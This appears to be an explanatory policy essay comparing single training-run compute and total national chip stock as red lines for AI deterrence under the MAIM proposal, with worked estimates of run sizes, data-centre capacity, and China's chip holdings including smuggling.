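# Single training-run size versus total national compute stock as a trigger for deterrence

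## What a deterrence trigger must do, and the two quantities proposed for it

Deterrence means discouraging someone, usually a government, from an action by convincing them that it would fail or do them more harm than good. Most of the theory was developed for invasions and nuclear weapons, but since 2025 some strategists have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI). They expect a government to threaten sabotage if it sees that a rival is close to building an overwhelmingly powerful AI system, and they think the threat may persuade the rival to hold back.

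Such a threat needs a trigger, or red line, which is an observable condition that should bring the threatened response when it is met. A run trigger is a threshold on the computation used in one training run, the long calculation that produces an AI model. A stock trigger is a threshold on all the AI chips a state controls, whatever they are used for. The choice matters because a country can be far over one threshold and well under the other.

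### The MAIM proposal

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out the best-known version of the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Superintelligence here means AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and Khoja restate the reasoning in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). A state with sole access to superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, perhaps even weapons that undo nuclear deterrence. It might also lose control of the AI, which would endanger its allies as well as its enemies. Rivals could not rely on a promise of good behaviour, so they will threaten to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

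Unlike nuclear retaliation, which answers an attack that has already begun, MAIM calls for sabotage before any attack. Its trigger must therefore be a proxy for a future harm that might never happen, rather than an unmistakable event like a missile launch.

The threatened sabotage comes in steps, which strategists call an escalation ladder. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a progression from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical attacks, and finally to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the milder methods gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether those methods work.

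The ladder mixes two kinds of threat, denial and punishment. Mazarr (2021), in *Understanding Deterrence*, defines denial as making an act infeasible or unlikely to succeed, for example by stationing enough troops to defeat an invasion. Punishment means threatening wider penalties, such as severe sanctions or nuclear escalation. Mazarr reports that most classic studies rate denial as more reliable, because an aggressor may doubt that the other side will carry out a punishment that is risky for both. Corrupting a training run or wrecking its data centre is denial, while attacking a rival's ports or power stations because it trained a model would be punishment.

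MIRI doubts that denial would be strong enough on its own. If a rival corrupts a training run, the developer can restart from the last good saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have. If sabotage merely delays a project that could bring world dominance, a determined government may put up with the delay, and the state making the threat will move towards punishment, which carries a greater risk of war. Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that the threat of destruction gives a state little reason to halt its program, because it loses the program either way.

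Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a rival that presses on, because it pushes the rival towards less risky methods and diverts its spending from research to protection. They also doubt that a government would press on at all costs if it expected this kind of response. There is no case yet on which to test this prediction about leaders under pressure.

### Why critics want an earlier line

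MAIM's red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research fully autonomously, as distinct from human researchers using AI as an assistant. In a post that MIRI quotes, Hendrycks says he expects a recursion to take months and that outsiders could notice and disrupt it.

MIRI's main objection is that this line comes about as late as possible. Software companies already have legitimate reasons to run AIs that write code autonomously, and the step from there to a decisive military advantage may be short. A rival would need very good surveillance and very fast reactions to act in time. AI research also approaches the line gradually. Each generation of models speeds up the research a little more, so there is no particular day when it becomes "fully" autonomous.

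Setting the trigger earlier, at the abilities that make a recursion possible, is of limited help because developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a given task. A model that is better at programming in general is probably also better at AI research, even if nobody intended it. A foreign intelligence service has to judge all this from a distance.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would leave time to act. If those projections are wrong, they say, inspections and other transparency measures would let states commit to earlier lines with wider safety margins. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. MIRI argues that the appeal to transparency is circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to get states to accept inspections, but without inspections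 nobody knows when to carry out the threat.

A government could avoid this circularity with a line it can monitor without its rival's help. MIRI suggests looking for one in the fabrication of advanced chips and the concentration of computing power in data centres. It accepts that a line this early would hold back advanced AI development altogether, along with some of its benefits.

### Runs, clusters and stocks

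That suggestion doesn't specify what a government should count. Delaney's review of the MAIM debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, mentions two quantities that a state could increase so gradually that no single step would provoke a response: its installed computing capacity and the size of its training runs. This tactic is called salami-slicing. A numerical threshold for either quantity would at least define when an increase had gone too far.

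A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is the total FLOP it uses. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. Because countries own many kinds of AI chip, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e) by comparing each chip's peak speed with that of one Nvidia H100. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and a chip half as fast counts as half an H100e. A cluster is a group of chips with connections fast enough for them to work on one training run together. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves, which is always below 100%. The national stock is every AI chip the state controls, including idle chips and chips outside clusters.

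The size of a run then follows from four numbers:

run size = chips in the cluster × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Take two invented countries. Each trains one model for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) on its largest cluster, at 40% utilisation.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| National stock | 1,000,000 H100e | 300,000 H100e |
| Largest cluster | 100,000 H100e | 300,000 H100e |
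| Size of the run | 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.04 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Over a run trigger of 10²⁷ FLOP? | No | Yes |
| Over a stock trigger of 500,000 H100e? | Yes | No |

Country A uses most of its chips to serve ordinary customers, while Country B has put all of its chips into one project. A government worried about what B is doing this year would want a trigger based on the size of a single training run, while one worried about what A could do next year would want a trigger based on total national compute. A might gather its chips into one large cluster, and the less time it would need to turn them into a finished run (its breakout time), the less reassuring its present restraint should be.

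### An act and a condition

Much of the comparison between the two triggers depends on the difference between an act, starting a training run, and a condition, holding chips.

A threat can deter a training run in the ordinary way before it starts. Once the run has started, the response has to land before it finishes, because a finished run leaves behind a file of model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Bombing the cluster afterwards does not destroy a copy of that file stored elsewhere.

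Country B's run passes 10²⁷ FLOP during its 97th day, with less than four days left. A government that waited until the run crossed that threshold would have almost no time to act. So a workable run trigger has to either apply when the rival starts a run of a certain *planned* size, which means guessing at the plan, or use a threshold well below the size the government fears.

A condition has no such deadline. Country A is over the stock line today and will still be over it next month, so its rival can take time to count again. But a line on a condition creates a different problem when the other side has already crossed it. Telling A not to go beyond its present million chips is deterrence, which tries to prevent an action, while telling it to give up half of them is compellence, which Mazarr defines as an effort to force an actor to do something.

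Nuclear policy contains both kinds of line. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, observe that the officially recognised nuclear powers accept each other's possession of the weapons and draw the line at a launch. For other states, building the weapons is itself the line. Governments trying to stop a new nuclear program have had several possible lines. Altman and Miller (2017), in *Red lines in nuclear nonproliferation*, mention enriching uranium, constructing a weapon and testing one. They found almost no academic work on the trade-offs among these options after seventy years of nuclear weapons, and the literature on AI triggers is less than two years old.

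Governments do not yet treat any AI act or condition as they would a nuclear launch. According to Wildeford and Delaney, the world currently considers AI training normal and legitimate, and missile strikes on data centres unacceptable. For MAIM to hold, governments would have to start regarding a frontier training run, or the building of large data centres, as an act of war.

### Seven conditions for deterrence

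MIRI draws on deterrence theory, Mazarr's work in particular, for a checklist of what successful deterrence requires:

1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The state making the threat can monitor the line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. Its capability to carry out the threat is credible.
5. Its will to do so is credible.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the rival stands to gain.
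7. The rival is responsive enough to costs and benefits.

Choosing between a run trigger and a stock trigger mainly affects whether the rival can get around the line, whether anyone can monitor it, and whether it can be stated in terms both sides understand. Capability, will, potency and responsiveness depend more on weapons, resolve and what each side thinks superintelligence is worth. The trigger can still affect them, because a line that the rival crosses late leaves less time for sabotage to succeed, and leaders may hesitate to attack over a line that looks arbitrary.

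Both triggers can be evaded, because they are meant to deter a state from building an AI system that upsets the balance of power, and neither FLOP nor chips measure that directly. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American policymakers in January 2025. DeepSeek had built R1 with much less money and infrastructure than leading US models required, partly through better algorithms. As algorithms improve, a dangerous system needs a smaller training run and fewer chips, so a line fixed today will gradually become too high. Developers can also extend a model's abilities considerably after its main training, and the run trigger will miss that work if it stops counting when the run ends.

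MIRI's checklist has no matching requirement that harmless conduct stay below the line, and it probably needs one. AI Frontiers describes a scenario in which the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips, concludes that China is surging towards superintelligence, and responds with sabotage, when the chips were for a nationwide cloud computing service. A stock trigger is especially prone to this mistake because, by definition, it counts chips regardless of their purpose.

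Some of this mismatch may be unavoidable. The interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found its participants divided on whether red lines are an effective policy at all, and even supporters saw problems in applying them. "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the feared intelligence explosion, one participant said. FLOP and chip counts are about as concrete as a red line can be. They are attractive because a government might be able to check them, but they are only loosely connected to the danger.

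A country's total stock of chips appears easier to monitor than a training run. A run takes place inside a building, ends within weeks or months, and can look from outside like other heavy use of the same machines. Chips are physical objects that someone has to manufacture, ship, house and power for years. However, a country's chips may be spread over many sites, while a run trigger requires close monitoring only of sites large enough to host a run above the threshold.

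Both are easier to communicate than a recursion, because each consists of a number and a counting rule. Two governments would have to agree on the details of that rule, such as when a pair of linked runs counts as one, or how to rate a chip that has no close Nvidia counterpart. Freedman (2021), in *The Evolution of Deterrence Strategy and Research*, argues that deterrence works best when red lines are unambiguous, established over time and linked with vital interests. A new FLOP threshold would be unambiguous, but at first it would be neither established nor linked with vital interests.

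As of early December 2026, no state is known to have announced either trigger, though one could have given a private warning. The closest public equivalent is a think-tank proposal, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level across a wide variety of tasks. Its executive summary urges Washington to find a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance thresholds of leading systems, and to run a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The summary gives no number of FLOP or chips at which the United States should intervene. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, presented the proposal as a call to consider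 bombing Chinese data centres, which goes further than the summary does.

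## Measuring a rival's largest training run from outside

Before a government can measure a rival's training run, it has to decide which computation counts as part of the run. European and American lawmakers have had to define this for companies they regulate, so their definitions are a natural starting point.

### What counts as one run

Developers train a model in stages. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on narrower material and use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful attempts at tasks. They may train the same model further months later.

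The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Anything the original developer adds later, before or after release, counts as part of the same model, according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's summary of the official guidelines. Another company that modifies the model becomes responsible for a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute.

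The United States chose a figure ten times higher. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government on models they trained, or planned to train, with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered any single-site cluster with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California put the 10²⁶ figure into a state law, SB 53, that September. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that the law applies to developers that "trained or initiated the training" of such a model, so a company can fall under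 it before the run ends.

These definitions would cause problems as a basis for deterrence. Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and then uses another 1.5 × 10²⁶ to improve it. Under cumulative counting, the model has passed 10²⁷, although neither job reached that size on its own. A foreign observer would have to know that both jobs belonged to the same model to notice this. The EU's one-third rule has the opposite weakness because it treats the original developer and the modifier as unrelated, while a state that controls both could have them take turns training one model.

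The laws also count every operation equally, whatever its precision. AI chips perform about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so a developer that switches to 8-bit reaches the threshold in about half the time on the same machines.

A regulator can tolerate such problems because developers know how much compute they have used and can argue their case. Under the AI Act, a developer over the threshold may try to persuade the Commission that its model isn't among the most capable, and a mistake leads to some extra paperwork. A foreign government that used run size as a trigger would have to estimate the compute itself, and an error could lead to sabotage.

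### From rooftops to FLOP

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates the computing power of large data centres from public evidence. Its *Methodology* describes most of the steps an outside analyst would follow.

The analyst first has to find the site, from news reports, company announcements, building permits and satellite images. AI data centres give off so much heat that their cooling equipment usually stands outside or on the roof. They also have rows of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. In December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. (Searching for sites that a state has deliberately hidden is part of counting its whole stock.)

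The cooling equipment then gives an estimate of power. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, so its staff can count the units and fans in an image and estimate how much heat they could remove. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An estimate can be badly wrong if someone misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI's staff once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which is impossible for a building that size.

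To estimate the number of chips, the analyst divides the power by what each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network. That requires knowing the type of chip, which Epoch AI usually infers from purchase records, allowing three months between sale and installation. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100e on 170 MW, or about 480 per megawatt. The largest American campus, which uses Nvidia chips, has nearly 1,200 per megawatt. An analyst who assumed Nvidia chips at Horinger would overstate its computing power by a factor of about 2.5.

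Finally, the analyst multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the utilisation and the length of the run. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30–50%, but it may be lower in China. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15–35% for pretraining on the H800, a chip with the H100's peak speed but slower memory and connections.

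### A worked example: Colossus 2

Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's campus in Memphis, Tennessee, is the largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's database, with an estimated 1,475,000 H100e and 1,246 MW at the end of November 2026. The table shows how a foreign analyst might estimate the size of a run that started there then, and it applies the factor of 1.4 to the chip count. Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI itself all use the campus, so the share that one run could occupy is a guess. The run's length is also a guess.

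| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips on the campus (H100e) | 1,050,000 | 1,475,000 | 2,070,000 |
| Share of them in the run | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Peak speed per H100e (FLOP per second) | 0.99 × 10¹⁵ (16-bit) | 1.98 × 10¹⁵ (8-bit) | 1.98 × 10¹⁵ (8-bit) |
| Utilisation | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Length of the run | 60 days | 90 days | 120 days |
| **Size of the run (FLOP)** | **4 × 10²⁶** | **4.5 × 10²⁷** | **2.1 × 10²⁸** |

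The high value is about fifty times the low one. The five factors are unlikely to be all low or all high, so these values are outer limits rather than a forecast. The chip count contributes only a factor of two to the spread. The remaining factor of about 27 comes from the share of the campus, the number format, the utilisation and the duration, none of which a satellite can photograph.

A run trigger of 10²⁷ FLOP, the figure used earlier for Countries A and B, lies between the low and central values. The analyst could tell a minister that the campus is probably able to exceed the trigger, but not that anyone is doing so.

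### What imagery and power data miss

SpaceXAI's older Memphis site is close to a natural experiment. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* reports that Anthropic signed an agreement in May 2026 to use all of the site's computing capacity, which is about as big a change as a data centre can undergo without new construction. Epoch AI examined an image from mid-June and found no major changes since February, apart from some solar panels next door.

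Imagery is no better at distinguishing training from inference, which means running a finished model for users. TechNode (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, describes DeepSeek's plan to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a new site in Inner Mongolia. The company reportedly intends to use them for inference and has no current plans to train on them. Bloomberg learned this from people familiar with the matter, and satellite images probably could not have revealed it. DeepSeek could also change its plans after installing the chips.

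A large campus also doesn't imply a large training run. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that the largest site at the time could complete more than twenty runs the size of that used for GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, every month. From outside, twenty medium-sized jobs look much like one very large job. Epoch AI counts buildings within about 10 km of each other as a single data centre whether or not a network connects them, so it may also be unclear whether the chips form one cluster.

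A training run's start date matters because it determines how long a government has left to respond. Satellite images can show roughly when a building began operating. At Horinger, Epoch AI relied on colour distortions around moving fan blades, water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked out front. But a building may operate for months before a run begins, and the chips available can change quickly. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* records 278,000 H100e at the campus in January 2026 and 1,112,000 in mid-June, so a run that started in late June could have used four times as many H100e as one that started in January.

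Training and inference load chips differently, so electricity data might help distinguish them. But in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think it would probably be difficult to classify a cluster's work from its power consumption if a well-resourced state were trying to disguise it. They are more hopeful if inspectors can also look at the code for a while, which would give them correctly labelled examples to compare with.

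### What spies, insiders and company filings add

An engineer on the project would know most of what the satellites miss, including when the run started and how large it is supposed to be. Even two figures from an internal document could be enough. For most language models, the size of a run is approximately:

run size = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of words that the model learns from, counted again each time the developer repeats them. If a spy learned that a rival planned to train a model with one trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens, the formula would put the run at about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those the formula should count only the parameters used. Epoch AI prefers this method when the figures are available, because it doesn't require a guess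 about utilisation. The method also works before the run begins, which is an advantage for a run trigger.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, observe that intelligence agencies could gather such information without the rival's consent, through human sources, hacking and intercepted communications. They also say it is unclear how well this would work, and that third parties would struggle to check the findings. The difficulty of checking could be serious for deterrence, because a government that bombs a data centre on the word of a secret source may be unable to show its allies that the rival crossed the threshold.

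Companies sometimes reveal a good deal about their computing capacity. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2 are probably firmer than the table assumes, because SpaceX listed processors and megawatts in the filing for its share offering. OpenAI has published the total power of its computing fleet, which grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. But companies disclose this to attract investors and customers, and a secret government project would have no such reason. The developer's notices to Brussels go to a regulator rather than to a foreign rival.

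Once a developer releases a model, outsiders can also estimate its training compute by comparing its scores on standard tests with those of models whose compute they know. These estimates are useful for calibrating the other methods, but they come too late for a trigger based on run size.

### Estimates of the largest runs

As of September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, even though xAI had released Grok 4 more than a year earlier, in July 2025. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. At that pace, a run finished in December 2026 would use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times as much as Grok 4's. Growth may have slowed, but part of the gap probably exists because outsiders have been unable to measure some larger runs.

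Epoch AI sorts its estimates of training compute into three grades, with 90% intervals of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. An estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have an interval of 1.7 × 10²⁶ to 1.5 × 10²⁷ in the best grade, and 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁸ in the worst. Even GPT-4, a famous product from a company that journalists watch closely, is one of Epoch AI's examples of the worst grade, because its estimate relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of the run.

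Estimates of a developer's total computing power are tighter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million, so both bounds are within a factor of 1.4 of the central estimate. But such a total is a poor guide to the size of the largest run, because developers use most of their compute for other things.

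### How much compute goes into the final run

Before the final run, which produces a named model, a developer tests ideas at smaller scale, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with total spending on compute for research and development (R&D) at three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, 9.6% of it on final runs. The shares were 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. MiniMax's figure depends on a rough guess about its video models, and without them it falls to about 12%.

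These are shares of spending rather than FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so the final run's share of computation is probably somewhat higher than its share of spending. The sample is also only three companies, none of them a government under time pressure.

Serving customers takes another large share of a developer's compute. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. If final runs still took a tenth of the R&D half, they used about 5% of its total compute. An analyst who assumed that all of the developer's chips were working on one run would then overestimate the run's compute about twentyfold. With the same split, a developer could also make its next run much larger without buying more chips.

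Run size can fall while a program expands. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, although its yearly spending on R&D compute was on track to rise from about $5 billion to about $9 billion. A rival that watched only the largest run would have thought OpenAI was slowing down.

### Checking runs with the rival's cooperation

A rival that agreed to inspections could remove much of this guesswork. Baker and colleagues divide the work into checking that the declared uses of large clusters are accurate and checking that there are no undeclared ones.

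To check a declared run, inspectors could repeat parts of it in a separate data centre and compare the results. Both governments would have to trust that data centre not to leak the model, the data or the code, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

The main idea for undeclared runs is compute accounting. The owner keeps a register of how its chips have been used, inspectors verify as much of it as they can, and the owner then shows that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. How much they must verify depends on the threshold and the number of chips. Country A's million H100e could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁷ FLOP in that period, inspectors would have to verify about 71% of the chip-hours. For a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, they would have to verify 97%. Both percentages rise as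 the country adds chips.

Another approach is to make the chips unsuitable for large runs. Chips that train one model together must constantly exchange data, far more than a chatbot sends when it answers users in text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still serve customers but could not efficiently join a large run. Inspectors would need physical access to the machines but would not need to see any code.

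Baker and colleagues consider three kinds of equipment that could check the chips' work directly: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. They expect that all three can be circumvented until research and infrastructure advance substantially. Whistleblower programs and staff interviews need less preparation, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal or good at lying those people are.

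These assessments date from 2024 and 2025, and neither describes a system that governments could have installed at the time. Scher and Thiergart thought most methods needed years of research. They thought one of the more promising, a tamper-proof processor that sits beside each chip and monitors it, could be designed and tested in under two years and then fitted to existing hardware. A well-funded team that started when they published, in November 2024, could still have been testing the device in late 2026. No two governments are known to have agreed to use such equipment on each other. Physical inspections could begin sooner, and Scher and Thiergart think they can often substitute for the missing technology, but they require the rival's consent.

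## Counting the chips a rival state controls

If total national compute stock is the trigger for deterrence, an observer has to work out which chips a rival state controls, but not what those chips are doing.

### Whose chips?

A government could count the chips on its rival's territory, the chips that the rival's companies own in other countries, the chips those companies rent from foreign clouds, or every private chip that the rival could requisition in an emergency. Many chips would be included in some of these counts but not others. If a Chinese company rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia from a Singaporean owner, Beijing can't seize them, and Washington might persuade the owner to cut the company off. Until then, the company can do much the same work on them as on chips in Shanghai, and a state that wanted to destroy them would have to attack Malaysia.

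The location of a company's headquarters is not enough to show which state controls its chips. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, link Swiss-based companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain, only one of which is also found in Switzerland, while Vietnam hosts more of the chain than Vietnamese companies account for. They warn that neither a company's home country nor the place where it operates is enough to establish government control.

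Governments own few AI chips. When Epoch AI assigns chips to "China", it means companies based there, and it finds that even government-sponsored "sovereign AI" projects mostly belong to companies. A trigger based on state-owned chips would therefore miss nearly all of them, while counting all private chips means assuming that the state could commandeer them. Some states may find that easier than others. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, considers the possibility that China could pool its computing power but the United States could not. If so, the same number of private chips would be more worrying in China than in the United States.

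### A rule that put a number on countries

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which limited how many advanced chips whole countries could buy. The Trump administration announced in May that it was rescinding the rule, two days before most of it would have taken effect. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, the rule also dictated who could import the chips and where they could install them. Most countries outside a group of close allies received an allocation of about 50,000 H100s through 2027, which a government could double by signing an agreement with Washington, while China received no allocation.

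The rule's unit, "total processing performance", is worth copying. It is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The rule set the allocation at 790 million of these units. An H100 scores about 15,800 in either 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic, so switching between them would not change the total.

However, the allocations could leave out much of a country's chip stock. They covered only new exports, not chips the country already had or made itself. They also excluded small orders and chips that approved American cloud companies installed there. A country could have hosted several times its allocation without breaking the rule.

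Counting would at least have been easy, because the chips needed American export licences. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) notes that the rule would also have made data centre providers track and regularly report where they deployed advanced chips. A stock trigger aimed at China has no such licences or reports to draw on, and it has to cover chips that China makes, smuggles and rents.

### How many chips China has

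In 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk published two estimates of China's computing power. The first, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, is a supply-side count. It adds up the chips Chinese companies could have acquired through each route, mostly up to the end of 2025.

| Route | Low (H100e) | Median (H100e) | High (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 395,000 | 463,000 | 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 194,000 | 452,000 | 1,345,000 |
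| Chinese-made chips | 560,000 | 904,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Remote access | 600,000 | 1,026,000 | 1,800,000 |
| **Total** | **1.8 million** | **2.8 million** | **4.8 million** |

The count of legal imports is the most reliable part of the estimate, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies and designed most of these chips for China to comply with export controls. The largest group is about 1.5 million Nvidia H20s, equivalent to only 224,000 H100e. H100e is an imperfect measure of the H20, whose high memory bandwidth may make it better than an H100 at serving users.

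Huawei accounts for about 700,000 H100e of the Chinese-made chips. Sales figures for Chinese chips come largely from company reports, so much of the uncertainty is in converting those figures into H100e. It is also unclear whether the chips reach their rated speeds in practice.

ChinaTalk calls remote access "the mother of all uncertainties". Its estimate starts with clusters built abroad for Chinese companies, chiefly one in Johor, Malaysia, for ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. It then adds ranges for chips rented in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, and applies a multiplier for undiscovered capacity. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves Chinese companies, and none would answer. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, could narrow China's remote access only to between 670,000 and 9 million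 H100e. The top of that range is nearly half of all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

Smuggling and remote access together account for about three quarters of the gap between ChinaTalk's low and high totals. That range is also probably too wide, because its ends are almost exactly the sums of the four low estimates and the four high estimates. It would be right only if all four estimates erred in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the 90% range would be roughly 2.2 to 4 million.

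The definition of control matters about as much as the errors do. Excluding chips that China uses remotely lowers the median estimate from 2.8 million to 1.8 million H100e. With a stock trigger of 2.5 million, that exclusion would move China from above the threshold to well below it, even if everyone agreed on the facts about each chip.

### Two methods, one answer

In ChinaTalk's second estimate, Nick Corvino works from demand, calculating how much computing power China would need to train its models and serve its users. The supply-side and demand-side estimates were made separately and compared only at the end, when both came to roughly 2.8 million H100e. ChinaTalk's later article *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* gives the result as 2.5 to 2.8 million.

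The agreement is some evidence against a gross error. If China had 15 million H100e, the supply-side count would have to miss most of the chips and the demand-side estimate most of their use. But two estimates with wide ranges can easily have similar midpoints by chance. The largest item in ChinaTalk's demand-side inference estimate is business use, which Corvino puts at about 40% of the American level, although companies in both countries disclose little about it. He is also unsure how much compute surveillance and recommendation systems need, and says he may have missed some uses entirely. He trusts the total to within a factor of ten and would be surprised if it were much more accurate than that.

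A stock trigger has to count idle chips, but a demand-side estimate can't detect them because they serve no demand. If China were quietly stockpiling chips for a large training run, Corvino's method would produce the same estimate as before.

### Estimating what smugglers hide

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the most detailed public attempt to measure chip smuggling. It estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI computing power.

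Epoch AI estimated smuggled compute from both ends of the trade. At the export end, it added up all the chips publicly alleged to be diverted or missing, and got about 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up nearly 90% of this total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment, and Bloomberg's reporting on Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, implies that about 50,000 of its chips are unaccounted for. Epoch AI then lowered the total to account for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling.

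The second adjustment is mostly a guess. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have detected about 25% of the smuggling, but allows for a range of 10% to 80%, drawing partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 200,000 of the known H100e reached China, a detection rate of 80% implies a total of 250,000, while a rate of 10% implies 2 million.

Epoch AI made its China-side estimate by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. Reporters had found dozens of dealers in 2024, each of which might sell anywhere from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. This method gave a median of 700,000 H100e, compared with 530,000 for the export-side estimate. Epoch AI then combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the export figures because they rest on specific cases.

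ChinaTalk's lower median of 452,000 is not strong independent support, because both it and Epoch AI's estimate draw on a 2025 CNAS working paper, which estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. The two differ mainly because Epoch AI thinks more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer, faster Blackwell generation. If ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's median instead of its own, its total would rise to about 3.1 million.

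A single news story can change these estimates. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100e to 312,000 after the Supermicro case became public, although China had acquired no more chips in the meantime.

Trade records offer another check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. Customs records can also differ for innocent reasons, such as how each country treats goods in transit, and some of these servers may also appear in the allegations. The finding therefore makes large-scale smuggling more credible, but it doesn't add a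 known number of chips to the total.

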